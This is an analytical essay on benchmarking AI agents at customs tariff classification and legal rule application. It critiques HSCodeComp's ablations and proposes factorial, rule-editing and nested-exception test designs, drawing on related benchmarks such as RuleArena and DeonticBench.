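SmolAgents leads Gemini Deep Research by one product, which can't be significant however their individual answers compare. Its lead of six over Manus is significant only if Manus got nothing right that SmolAgents got wrong. Its lead of eight over Grok DeepSearch is significant only if Grok DeepSearch got at most two products right that SmolAgents got wrong. Lan and colleagues don't report how many such products there were for either agent.

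Settling the comparison with Gemini would require a much larger test. If the true difference were two points, and the systems disagreed about as often as GPT-5 and SmolAgents did, the test would need roughly 4,000 products to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

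## Separating rule application from retrieval, recall and reading the product

A precise score still doesn't show why an agent got a product wrong. One HSCodeComp listing is for disposable gloves, with "Nitrile" in the title and "PVC" under material. An agent relied on the title and chose heading 4015, for gloves of rubber, but the label is in heading 3926, for articles of plastics. Lan and colleagues attribute the error to missing domain knowledge. Yet the agent noted that PVC gloves would belong in Chapter 39, so it had the right rule and disagreed with the labellers about the material. Its ten-digit code was also obsolete, so the answer would have scored zero even if the gloves had been nitrile. Exact-match scoring treats this error the same as a misread exclusion.

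### Five causes of a wrong code

The car horn, which belongs in heading 8512, could go wrong in at least five ways:

| Cause | What happens to the horn | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not find the rule | It never opens heading 8512 | Supply the deciding headings and notes |
| It did not know the list of codes | It reaches 8512.30 but gives a ten-digit number that doesn't exist | Supply the valid codes |
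| It misread the product | It takes the horn for a loudspeaker | Supply facts that an expert has extracted |
| Its general reasoning failed | It loses track of its own earlier steps | Add a matched task without exceptions |
| It misapplied the rule | It reads the exclusion in 8531 and chooses 8531 anyway | None: this is what the other controls try to isolate |

Any of these controls can reveal too much. A prompt that contained only the exclusion in heading 8531 would almost give away the answer. The test builder should turn off search and supply every heading that competes for the product, with its notes and some irrelevant text. The list of codes should also cover all the competing headings. A code number is useless without its line of text from the schedule, so the list must include that text, which unavoidably supplies some of the rules.

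The expert's facts should be neutral. For the horn, the expert might say that it runs on 12 volts, makes a loud sound and comes with a bracket for a car's engine bay. An expert who wrote "signalling equipment of a kind used for motor vehicles" would be applying the rule for the agent. Facts are harder to separate from rule application when the rule's wording is vague, because choosing the facts that matter is part of the judgement.

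The matched task should require about as much reading and as many steps as the original. A test builder could rewrite heading 8531 as signalling apparatus for buildings and 8512 as signalling apparatus for vehicles. The agent would still compare the horn with two headings, but neither heading would explicitly exclude goods covered by the other.

### A factorial example

A factorial design tests all eight combinations of supplying or withholding the rules, the codes and the facts. Suppose an agent classifies the earlier plan's 100 exclusion-only cases under each combination. All the scores here are invented.

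| Rules supplied | Codes supplied | Facts supplied | Correct (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 40% |
| Yes | No | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | No | 48% |
| No | No | Yes | 44% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 66% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 76% |

The four conditions with the rules average 62%, and the four without them average 46%, so the rules add 16 points on average. By the same calculation, the codes add 13 points and the facts add 6.

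How much the rules help depends on what else the agent has. They add 10 points when it has neither the codes nor the facts (40% to 50%) and 24 points when it has both (52% to 76%). One reason might be that finding the right heading doesn't help an agent that can't produce a valid code. Removing one component at a time from the full system would give losses of 24, 20 and 10 points. These add up to 54 points, although the three components together raised the score by only 36, so removing components one at a time doesn't show what share of the error each accounts for.

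With everything supplied, the agent still gets 24 of 100 cases wrong. Suppose that, with the same help, it gets 12 of 100 wrong on the matched task without exceptions. The exceptions then add an estimated 12 percentage points to the error rate. If the two sets of cases are independent, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points.

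This estimate applies to an agent that already has the text, the codes and the facts. It doesn't measure whether the agent can find an exclusion in the full tariff or pick out the relevant facts in a cluttered listing, which may be harder. It may also partly reflect wrong labels, which are probably more common among cases with exceptions. It assumes that the two tasks differ only in the exceptions, which is difficult to arrange.

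Cost is not much of an obstacle to running all eight conditions on all 632 products. Lan and colleagues put GPT-5's average cost at $0.11 per product without images and $0.23 with them. At those prices, the full set of runs would cost about $560 without images or $1,160 with them.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) used a full factorial design for legal questions, pairing every model that retrieved passages with every model that wrote answers. It counts a wrong answer that sticks to the retrieved text as a retrieval error if the relevant passage was missing and as a reasoning error if the passage was there. This classification is easy to apply, but a model that failed without the passage might have failed with it too. Rerunning the question with the passage supplied would test this.

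### What HSCodeComp's ablations measure

Lan and colleagues changed the components of their best agent, SmolAgents with GPT-5 and product images. The "decision rules" are the one-page GRI summary that the labellers used.

| Configuration | Ten-digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default: tariff rules and rulings | 46.83% |
| Decision rules added | 43.83% |
| Tariff rules removed | 36.73% |
| Rulings removed | 46.53% |

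It isn't clear whether the last two runs included the decision rules. In the text, the loss from removing the tariff rules is 10.1 points, measured from a baseline of 46.83%. But in the appendix table, the full system is the one with the decision rules, which scored 43.83%, and from that baseline the loss is 7.1 points.

The ablation score of 36.73% doesn't match any whole number of products out of 632, but it does match 18 out of 49, and 49 is the size of the subset used to test commercial agents. SmolAgents got 21 of those 49 right, so if the ablation used the same subset, the loss was only three products. The match may be a coincidence, since 46.53% doesn't fit a total of 632 or 49 either, and some products may have dropped out of both runs. The item-level results would show which products the ablation used.

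#### Is the task "rule-centric"?

Lan and colleagues conclude from the loss that the task is "rule-centric" and not mainly about retrieval. The ablation can't establish this, because the agent gets the tariff rules by retrieving them. Removing the rules should lower the score whether the difficulty lies in finding them or in applying them.

The tariff source also contains the list of valid codes, so removing it takes away both the rules and the codes. Without tools or images, GPT-5 got 449 products wrong, and according to Lan and colleagues' charts, 197 of its answers were codes that were outdated or had never existed. SmolAgents, which had access to the tariff source, gave only 44 such codes. But it classified only 58 of those 197 products correctly. For at least 95 of the others, it gave a different kind of wrong answer, presumably a valid code for some other product in most cases. Access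 to the tariff source therefore seems to have replaced many invalid codes with valid ones without correcting the classification.

Lan and colleagues report only the ten-digit score for the run without tariff rules. Scores at each level of the code would help show what the agent needed. A drop confined to the last four digits would suggest that it mainly needed the list of codes, while a drop at the heading would be better evidence that it needed the rules.

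The removal may also have been incomplete. The agents had Google Search. For the gloves, an agent searched for the US schedule by name, and for a set of PVC stickers, an agent limited its search to the CBP rulings site. Lan and colleagues don't say they blocked such searches during the ablations, so an agent without the tariff tool or the CROSS browser might still have found some of the same text.

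#### The rulings

The effect of the rulings is even less certain. In the main text, removing them lowers the score by 0.3 points, or about two products. In the appendix, the drop is 4.61 points, or about 29 products, but no two scores in the table differ by that amount. If the appendix table's baseline of 43.83% is the right one, removing the rulings raised the score by 2.7 points. A small effect is plausible because the labellers rarely found a ruling on a similar product, but it can't be confirmed from these results.

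#### The decision rules

Adding the decision rules lowered SmolAgents' score by 3 points but raised that of Aworld, another agent framework, from 41.30% to 42.95%. The score of WebSailor, a third framework, hardly changed. Lan and colleagues conclude that agents can't use such rules effectively. The Aworld result appears in their October 2025 preprint but not in their July 2026 paper. Both changes could be due to chance. On a paired test, SmolAgents' drop is significant only if its runs with and without the rules differed on fewer than about 80 products, and Aworld's gain is significant only if its runs differed on about 20 at most.

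The summary's mistake about GRI 2(b) could also matter. Under the summary's version, an article of mixed materials stays under its original material, whereas the official rule leaves that choice to GRI 3. The two versions often lead to the same code. The summary's example, a plastic cup with a metal base, would probably count as plastic under GRI 3 too. But the codes can differ, as with the upholstered bed frames that CBP moved out of wooden furniture in July 2026. A wooden frame covered in fabric is still a bed frame, so under the summary's version it would have stayed in wooden furniture.

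An agent that follows the summary may therefore misclassify goods of mixed materials. But the labellers used the same summary, so the summary's mistakes should, if anything, have brought the agent's answers closer to the labels. The fall may have come from the extra text, from chance, or from agents applying the summary differently from the experts. The one published example, the GPS dog collar, doesn't help identify the cause, because the paper contradicts itself about the right code. A better experiment would compare agents given the official GRIs, the faulty summary, or an irrelevant page of the same length.

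#### The images

Adding product images is the closest HSCodeComp comes to a control for missing facts. Images raised SmolAgents with GPT-5 from 42.72% to 46.83%, a gain of about 25 products. That gain is statistically significant unless the two runs disagreed on more than roughly 150 products, so it is probably real. Images made almost no difference with other models in the same framework: Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.95 points, GPT-4o gained 0.28, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.10. The Gemini result, too, appears only in Lan and colleagues' preprint.

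The best agent scored about four points higher with a photograph, under the same rules. Some of its other errors probably also come from missing or misread facts. Giving it an expert's list of facts instead of a photograph would provide a better estimate of how many, because an agent can misread a photograph.

### Experiments that supply the rules

Legal researchers have separated the steps further. An early example, *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021), splits the question of whether a statute applies to a case into four smaller tasks, so that a wrong answer can be traced to one of them.

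*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It uses US bankruptcy law, which lets debtors keep some property from their creditors, such as a car up to a certain value. The prompt contains the relevant statutes, so the model doesn't have to find them. The model must work out which state or federal exemptions are available, match them to the debtor's property, apply the dollar limits and find the combination that protects the most. The experimenters can supply the correct answer to any of the earlier steps.

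GPT-5 scored 0.714 on matching property to exemptions, measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and extra answers. The score rose to 0.983 when the prompt also stated which exemptions were available. Most of the error in matching therefore came from the previous step, determining which exemptions are available, which depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing. Servantez and colleagues call an error carried over from an earlier step "propagation error" and an error in the step itself "stage error". GPT-5's stage error on this task was only about 0.017. A similar experiment with the tariff would give the agent the correct chapter or heading and measure its accuracy on the steps that follow.

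Supplying correct information sometimes made models worse. When GPT-5 calculated the value of the unprotected property, giving it the list of available exemptions raised its score from 0.650 to 0.917, but giving it the exemptions for each item lowered its score to 0.588. Servantez and colleagues suggest that training has taught reasoning models to solve problems from start to finish, so a partial solution disrupts them. That may be right, but all six reasoning models did worse with the item-by-item exemptions than with only the list, so the way the prompt presented the extra answers could also be responsible. Either way, test builders can't assume that such a control only makes the task easier.

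OpenExempt also shows that errors caused by irrelevant facts can look like poor rule application. Servantez and colleagues added details such as a savings account that a debtor managed for a nephew. The statutes were available both with and without these details. OpenAI's o3 was no worse at matching property to exemptions (0.816 before, 0.832 after), but its score for finding the best overall combination fell from 0.876 to 0.148. This is a reason for a tariff test to run the expert-facts control on long cases as well as short ones.

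*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested a model on numerical questions about credit-card agreements, counting answers within 0.2% as correct. The model got 75.5% right with the whole agreement and 72.9% with eight excerpts chosen by a search system. Manual inspection suggested that most of the drop came from terms missing from the excerpts. Retrieval therefore accounted for only a small part of the error, but the 24.5% of answers that were wrong with the full agreement could include mistakes in arithmetic and reading as well as misapplied terms.

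The gap is larger when an agent must also act on the rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 customer-service tasks for a fictional bank with 698 documents of policies, products and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it. The average task depends on 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

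GPT-5.2 was the best agent with search, completing 25.5% of attempts. When the prompt contained the necessary documents, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 39.7%. Shi and colleagues rightly infer that better search alone wouldn't solve the tasks. But the two results come from different models, so the 14-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Misapplied policy doesn't explain all of the remaining 60% either, because an agent can also fail by mishandling the conversation or making one wrong tool call out of many, and the test counts only the final state of the bank's database. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

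### Changing one rule

With real rules, an agent can give the right answer from memory even when the text is in front of it. A test builder can check for this by editing a rule so that the right answer changes. For the car horn, deleting heading 8531's exclusion of goods of 8512 wouldn't be enough, because GRI 3 might still put the horn in 8512. A cleaner edit also adds an exclusion to 8512 for goods of 8531. The car horn then moves to 8531, while a factory horn belongs in 8531 under both versions.

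Two scores measure whether the agent's answers change when they should:

```
change score = A / B
  B = products whose right code differs between the two versions
  A = those for which the agent gets both codes right

stay score = C / D
  D = products whose right code is the same in both versions
  C = those for which the agent gets both codes right
```

The table applies them to the two horns and three imaginary agents:

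| Agent | Car horn, real text | Car horn, edited text | Factory horn, real text | Factory horn, edited text | Accuracy | Change score | Stay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | 8512 | 8531 | 8531 | 8531 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Answers from memory | 8512 | 8512 | 8531 | 8531 | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| Switches after any edit | 8512 | 8531 | 8531 | 8512 | 75% | 1 | 0 |

The last two agents have the same accuracy but opposite faults. An agent that guessed at random between the two headings would average 0.25 on each score, so a change score near that level isn't evidence of rule-following. The prompt should also explain that the schedule is fictional, or a sensible agent may treat the edit as a mistake and ignore it.

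Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this with the tariff. The closest recent work, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), uses real amendments to Thai law. It collects 1,670 cases from three courts and tests 13 open-weight models with either the statute as it stood on the day of the decision or the current version. In one case, a woman in Thailand's social security scheme had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age payment. Siblings were not among the heirs under the text in force, but a 2015 amendment later added them. One model agreed with the court when given the old text and reached the opposite result when given the new one.

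Supplying the current version lowered the average score by 0.45 on a ten-point scale in the 428 cases where the amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower it in the 331 cases where only the wording had changed. This is the result one would hope for, since a model that ignored the supplied text would have lost nothing in either group. But averages can hide individual answers that changed for no good reason. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because the marking scheme credits reasoning as well as the outcome, and an amendment need not reverse the verdict.

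The same benchmark also ranks 33 current models on 500 of its cases. The best scored 7.78 out of 10 when it had to search for the law in force, and the best open-weight model scored 6.39. Search improved the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six, which is another sign that tools can hinder a model as well as help it. Only five open-weight models could recall any Thai law without search, so memory is less of a problem there than it would be with the US tariff.

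Changing a fact in a test case is easier than changing the rule, but it gives weaker evidence that a model is applying the rule. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) used 150 pairs of artificial cases that differed in one condition. After training on similar examples, a model got both cases right in 98.7% of pairs, against 30% for the baseline. It scored 73% on new rules that combined an exception with a numerical threshold. The paper acknowledges that the model could have learned a procedure specific to these templates. The experimenters had not yet run the decisive control, which would keep the facts and candidate answers fixed and change only the stated rule. They also propose deleting the rule, or replacing it with another case's rule, to measure how well the model does without a useful rule.

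### Removing what the agent already knows

A simpler precaution is to run every case without the rules and discard those the agent still gets right. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *CL-bench*, a benchmark that requires models to learn new material from the prompt, such as the laws of an imaginary country or an altered technical manual. When they removed this material from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them. The tasks clearly depend on the supplied text, although strict marking also lowers the figure, because an answer must meet every item on a checklist that averages 16.6 items per task.

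GPT-5 got the subheading right without tools in about 379 of HSCodeComp's 632 cases, so discarding those cases would leave about 253. It would also raise the share of wrong labels, because an agent that classifies a product correctly won't match a wrong label, and the case will be kept. If GPT-5 missed all 96 labels that Zhang and colleagues' audit rejected, those cases would rise from 15% of the benchmark to 38% of what remained. A test builder should therefore check the labels before filtering. It would also be better to filter with several runs of a different model, since a single run discards cases the model guessed correctly and keeps cases it would usually get right but happened to miss.

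An invented tariff makes a filter unnecessary. It might have a heading for "drells that emit a signal, other than those of heading 14", with definitions of all the made-up words. The builder can copy the real tariff's exclusions and residual categories, calculate the right answers, and produce as many new cases as needed.

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) did something like this with artificial statutes made of nested definitions in nonsense terms, such as a rule that every "parkinse" is also a "rolang". The experimenters varied how many levels there were and how many definitions each level had, then asked GPT-3 whether a given provision applied. GPT-3 struggled even with these simple statutes. That result is now only of historical interest, but the design is still useful. The statutes contained no exceptions, so they resemble the matched reasoning task in the factorial example,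 and adding exclusions to half of them would complete the comparison.

CL-bench has richer rules, but it is harder to tell from its results why a model failed. In its category for applying rule systems, which includes invented games, programming languages and regulations, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks. It solved more than 40% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on mathematical systems. Scores are low partly because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every item on a checklist. Tasks in this category have 14.6 items on average, so a model with a 91% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of them.

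Dou and colleagues also classified the failures. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the supplied material in 55.3% of its failures, misused the material in 61.5% and used the wrong format in 35.3%. These categories overlap, so they don't give the share of failures caused only by misapplied rules. Asking for a single code from an invented tariff would remove most of the formatting problem and make it easier to test the exclusions separately.

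Invented goods are much less useful for testing vague wording. Whether a lamp is "of a kind used for" bicycles depends on how people design, sell and use lamps. No such facts exist for an invented good, so the test builder would have to supply them in the prompt, and choosing them would settle much of the question in advance.

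## Testing exceptions when the answer can be computed

When an agent gets a tariff code wrong, it is often unclear whether it mishandled an exception, because the rule's wording may be vague or the label doubtful. Test builders can avoid most of this ambiguity by using rules precise enough for a program to compute the answer. They put the rules in the prompt and vary how many exceptions apply and how they combine. Baggage fees and income tax suit this approach because their rules have many exceptions and the answer is an amount of money.

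Running legal rules as a program is older than language models. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) recounts how, in 1986, Sergot and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules. In 2020, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme released SARA, a set of tax cases with the relevant parts of the US tax code already in Prolog. SARA's questions ask how much tax is owed or whether a claim about the tax is true.

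### A baggage fee with an exception to an exception

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Linda, a Business Class passenger who checks four bags on a US domestic flight. Her ticket costs $186. Her first two bags are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. There is a surcharge for heavy bags and another for large bags, but only the higher one applies to a bag that is both. The weight surcharge starts above 50 lb for a bag she pays for and above 70 lb for a free bag. The reference answer is $1,166.

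The case is a poor test of the weight rules. All four bags are oversized, and an agent that ignored weight would still get the correct answer, $1,166. Only one bag, at 54 lb and 63 inches, has a lower size or weight charge when it is free, $30 for its size instead of $100 for its weight. An agent would answer $1,236 if it missed the higher weight allowance for free bags, or if it knew the allowance but treated the first two bags on the list as the free ones. The rules in the prompt don't settle which bags are free, as Xiao and Cai (2026) point out in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. The reference program tries every choice of free bags and uses the lowest total.

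A cleaner version states which bags are free and keeps every bag within the size limit. Suppose Linda checks three bags: A (60 lb, free), B (80 lb, free) and C (60 lb, for which she pays $150). The weight surcharge is $100 up to 70 lb and $200 above that. The program below applies a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception:

```
bag(a, 60, free).
bag(b, 80, free).
bag(c, 60, charged).

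% Rule: a bag over 50 lb pays, unless it is exempt
pays(Bag) :- bag(Bag, W, _), W > 50, \+ exempt(Bag).

% Exception: a free bag is exempt, unless it is too heavy
exempt(Bag) :- bag(Bag, _, free), \+ too_heavy(Bag).

% Exception to the exception: over 70 lb is too heavy
too_heavy(Bag) :- bag(Bag, W, free), W > 70.

surcharge(Bag, 100) :- pays(Bag), bag(Bag, W, _), W =< 70.
surcharge(Bag, 200) :- pays(Bag), bag(Bag, W, _), W > 70.
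```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "the program cannot prove that". The last of these makes the rules defeasible, because a bag pays until the program can prove an exemption. The ticket and the fee for the third bag come to $336, and the surcharges bring the total to $636. Skipping any one clause gives a different answer:

| Clause skipped | Surcharge on A | Surcharge on B | Surcharge on C | Total |
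|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 | $100 | **$636** |
| Rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $336 |
| Exception | $100 | $200 | $100 | $736 |
| Exception to the exception | $0 | $0 | $100 | $436 |

A wrong total therefore shows which clause the agent probably missed. In Linda's original case, the agent would get the same answer even if it skipped the rule or the 70 lb limit, so the answer can't reveal either mistake.

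### RuleArena and the rules that models forget

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind, with 95 rules and 816 problems: 300 on American Airlines' luggage fees, 216 on player transactions in the NBA (the US basketball league), and 300 on US income tax. Programs compute the answers for luggage and tax, while people who know the league's rules wrote and labelled the basketball problems. The prompt contains the domain's rules, and problems get harder with more bags, teams or tax forms.

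RuleArena scores the choice of rules separately from their application. Recall is the share of the relevant rules that a model used, precision is the share of the rules it used that were relevant, and application correctness is the share of the rules it used that it applied correctly. On the easiest luggage problems, GPT-4o used 62% of the relevant rules and correctly applied 86% of the rules it used, but it reached the right total only 2% of the time. Missing a single rule usually makes the total wrong.

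The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1-preview. Without a worked example in the prompt, its accuracy was:

| Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage | 54% | 37% | 21% |
| Basketball | 44% | 47% | 24% |
| Tax | 72% | 28% | 19% |

For exceptions, the most useful result is the list of rules that models overlooked most often. Most of these rules apply only under certain conditions. In the luggage problems, models most often overlooked the rule that only the higher of a bag's two surcharges is charged, followed by what seems to be the weight allowance for free bags. Linda's case depends on both rules.

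The separate measures are less reliable than the accuracy scores. GPT-4o extracted the steps from each answer, for luggage and tax by filling in a form based on the correct calculation. The form may have had nowhere to record an irrelevant rule, which would explain why every model had a precision of exactly 100% in both domains.

Zhou and colleagues also tested other sources of difficulty. Adding tax forms that contained only zeros sharply reduced accuracy, but adding the same amount of meaningless text made little difference, so irrelevant rules did more harm than length alone. With one worked example, GPT-4o's accuracy on the easiest luggage problems rose from 32% to 44% when it could write Python code, so arithmetic explained some of its errors but not most.

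Newer models do much better on the tax problems than o1-preview, which averaged 40%. In November 2026, Xiao and Cai published results for three newer models on all 300 problems. They also found that 27 of the reference answers were wrong because the program omitted an instruction to replace a negative subtotal with zero.

| Model | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 80.3% | 87.0% |
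| Haiku 5.5 | 69.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.0% | 73.3% |

Results on the basketball problems have apparently improved less. The best result in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) was 44.2%, from DeepSeek-V4 on 156 of the problems, while o1-preview had averaged 41% on all 216. The rules were prepared differently for the two tests, so the comparison is rough. DeepSeek-V4 did better with about 21 retrieved rules than with all 195, which fits the earlier finding about irrelevant rules.

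### DeonticBench

DeonticBench, released in April 2026, combines SARA's tax cases and RuleArena's baggage problems with questions on state housing law and appeals in US immigration cases. Only the 676 tax and baggage tasks, out of 6,232 in total, have answers that can be calculated from precise rules. Another 5,314 are yes-or-no housing questions that don't describe a case, and the immigration answers come from real decisions.

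A model can answer in prose or write a Prolog program that computes the answer. If it writes a program, it must translate the statute as well as the facts, unlike in SARA. OpenAI's o3 wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept a task only if one of o3's two attempts ran without errors and gave the known answer. People checked a sample.

To find hard cases, Dou, Brena and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt every task twice through Prolog. They collected the tasks with at least one failure, and reviewers removed the ambiguous ones. The table gives the best scores on the hard subsets among eight general models and three coding models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Tossing a coin would usually score about 50.

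| Domain | Hard tasks | Measure | Best in prose | Best through Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bills | 35 | Accuracy | 41.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 45.8% (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Tax claims | 30 | Macro-F1 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Baggage fees | 80 | Accuracy | 47.0% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 95.5% (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | Macro-F1 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
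| Housing law | 78 | Macro-F1 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

All these models date from 2025, and there seem to be no scores for newer ones. The margins of error are also wide, around 15 points either way for tax bills. The researchers counted a case as hard when a model failed at Prolog, which biases the comparison between prose and Prolog.

The same problem affects a conclusion about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 scored higher in most settings, and the researchers infer that better general reasoning doesn't carry over to these tasks. But they selected the hard cases partly because GPT-5.2 had failed them, without considering GPT-5.1's results, so the subset was biased against GPT-5.2.

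Housing scores in prose are far below chance. The models must therefore often agree on the opposite of the label, so either they share a misreading or some labels are wrong. One published question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are "first heard in municipal court". The supplied statutes give jurisdiction to both district and municipal courts, and name the municipal court as the proper one where no district court operates. The label is yes, but a lawyer could reasonably answer no.

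The 95.5% for baggage has a different explanation, because it depended on worked examples in the prompt. Without them, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 25.6% through Prolog. Adding them raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8%. The examples came from the reference programs, which choose the free bags that make the total cost lowest. They probably showed the models this convention, which the rules leave out. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) translates RuleArena's rules into logic programs and fills this gap with an explicit instruction to minimize the cost.

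More reasoning effort did not consistently raise accuracy on tax bills, and sometimes lowered it. But the experiment had only 35 cases, too few to reliably detect a ten-point gain.

Training improved the scores of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, in some settings. It was trained first on the reference programs, then on preferences between good and bad programs, and finally with reinforcement learning. Its score on baggage with worked examples rose from 15.9% to 60.4%, but without examples it stayed below 1%. On tax bills, no combination of training and prompting reached 10%. The reinforcement learning gave full reward to any program that printed the right answer, even if it misapplied the rules.

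DeonticBench doesn't tag exceptions, so its scores can't be used to measure how often a model skipped one. But the researchers sorted the errors on cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all failed every time. For tax bills, about a third of the errors involved the wrong rule, and wrong facts were more common. They classed most baggage errors as numerical, but that category includes choosing the wrong bags as free, which is partly a question of interpretation.

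### Computed answers can also be wrong

One tax case shows how a faulty program can produce the right answer. Alice supports her father, Bob, and may claim a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for him. DeonticBench's reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, so it still reaches the correct total of $4,000. In the tax and immigration sets, Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of 618 reference programs, although all 618 give an accepted answer. Their review relied heavily on language models and may have missed others.

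Scoring can hide a skipped exception too. LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, reuses SARA's tax bills but accepts any answer within about 10%. Leaving Alice's exemption out of an otherwise correct calculation would raise the bill from $25,055 to $25,675, which the scorer would accept because the error is only 2.5%. DeonticBench allows an error of only $1. The LegalBench scorer also deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting its handling of decimals and zeros raised the scores of the three 2026 models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Because of the 10% tolerance, even the corrected scores are weak evidence of whether the models applied the exceptions.

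Faulty calculations may also partly explain why models did worse on OpenExempt, the bankruptcy test, when they were given the exemptions for each item. Some of the supplied amounts were too low because the program applied an exemption once where its own annotations let a married couple claim it twice. In a modified version with 69 cases, tried by Xiao and Cai, Haiku 5.5 got 50 right with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and 69 with no amounts.

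### Whether deeper exceptions are harder

Simpson and colleagues come closest to testing depth directly. They wrote 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft crews, with three levels of exception. They also wrote 58 cases under an insurance clause with five levels, and later expanded that set to 74. Their company, Aethis, has a rule engine that competes with language models on such tasks. The engine scored 100%, but the rules it ran also determined which answers counted as correct.

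| Model | Spacecraft, March 2026 | Spacecraft, April 2026 | Insurance, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not rerun | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | 72 of 74 |

By April, the best models made no mistakes on either set. On 20 harder insurance cases, four model configurations scored between 18 and 20. Three of them gave the wrong answer on the same case, in which a large project seemed to qualify for extra cover but did not meet an earlier condition.

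Stacked exceptions may not have caused the March failures, which makes them weaker evidence about depth. The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in all cases. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who needed only the second exemption. The models failed on a single exception that appeared beside a more complicated one.

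Chen, Li and colleagues define depth more carefully in *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026). A rule without exceptions has depth 0, a rule with a direct exception has depth 1, and a rule with an exception to an exception has depth 2 or more. They asked models to turn 2,290 legal and policy provisions into trees showing which clauses override which. Performance dropped sharply as depth increased, even after allowing for text length. However, a model might decide a case correctly without being able to draw the tree.

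Prompting can push a model into applying too many exceptions. When Simpson and colleagues used a prompt that stressed the separate exemptions, wrongful refusals on the spacecraft cases fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests professional norms, models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%. The model that is best at other types of rule may not be best at exceptions. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led on five of six types of rule, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on exceptions.

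Nobody seems to have varied how deeply exceptions are nested while holding everything else fixed. A baggage test could do so by starting with the rule that heavy bags incur a fee and adding three clauses, A, B and C. In the flat version, each clause is an exception to the rule. In the nested version, A is an exception to the rule, B to A, and C to B. The two versions can have the same length and facts, so a difference in accuracy would come mainly from the nesting.

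The nested version needs cases that stop at every level. An agent that reads only as far as A would do well on most of them:

| Conditions that hold | Right answer | Answer from an agent that stops at A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fee | Fee |
| A | No fee | No fee |
| A and B | Fee | No fee |
| A, B and C | No fee | No fee |

The agent fails only the third case. A test made up of the deepest cases alone would give it full marks.

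### What carries over to the tariff

The method suits clear exclusions, such as those among headings 8512, 8513, 8531 and 8539. A program could generate minimal pairs and flat or nested versions of the same exclusions. This would produce hundreds of labels without a panel of experts, but a specialist would still have to check the program.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret than in the baggage example. An agent that skips an exclusion may still have to choose between two headings under GRI 3, so there may be no single wrong code that identifies this mistake.

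Scores on tax and baggage tasks are a poor guide to how well the same agent would classify goods. They reflect arithmetic errors, and classification seldom requires arithmetic. The rulebooks are also much shorter. DeonticBench's tax statutes run to about 6,100 tokens (fragments of words) and its baggage rules to about 3,600. That is long enough to cause mistakes, but tariff notes run to thousands of pages.

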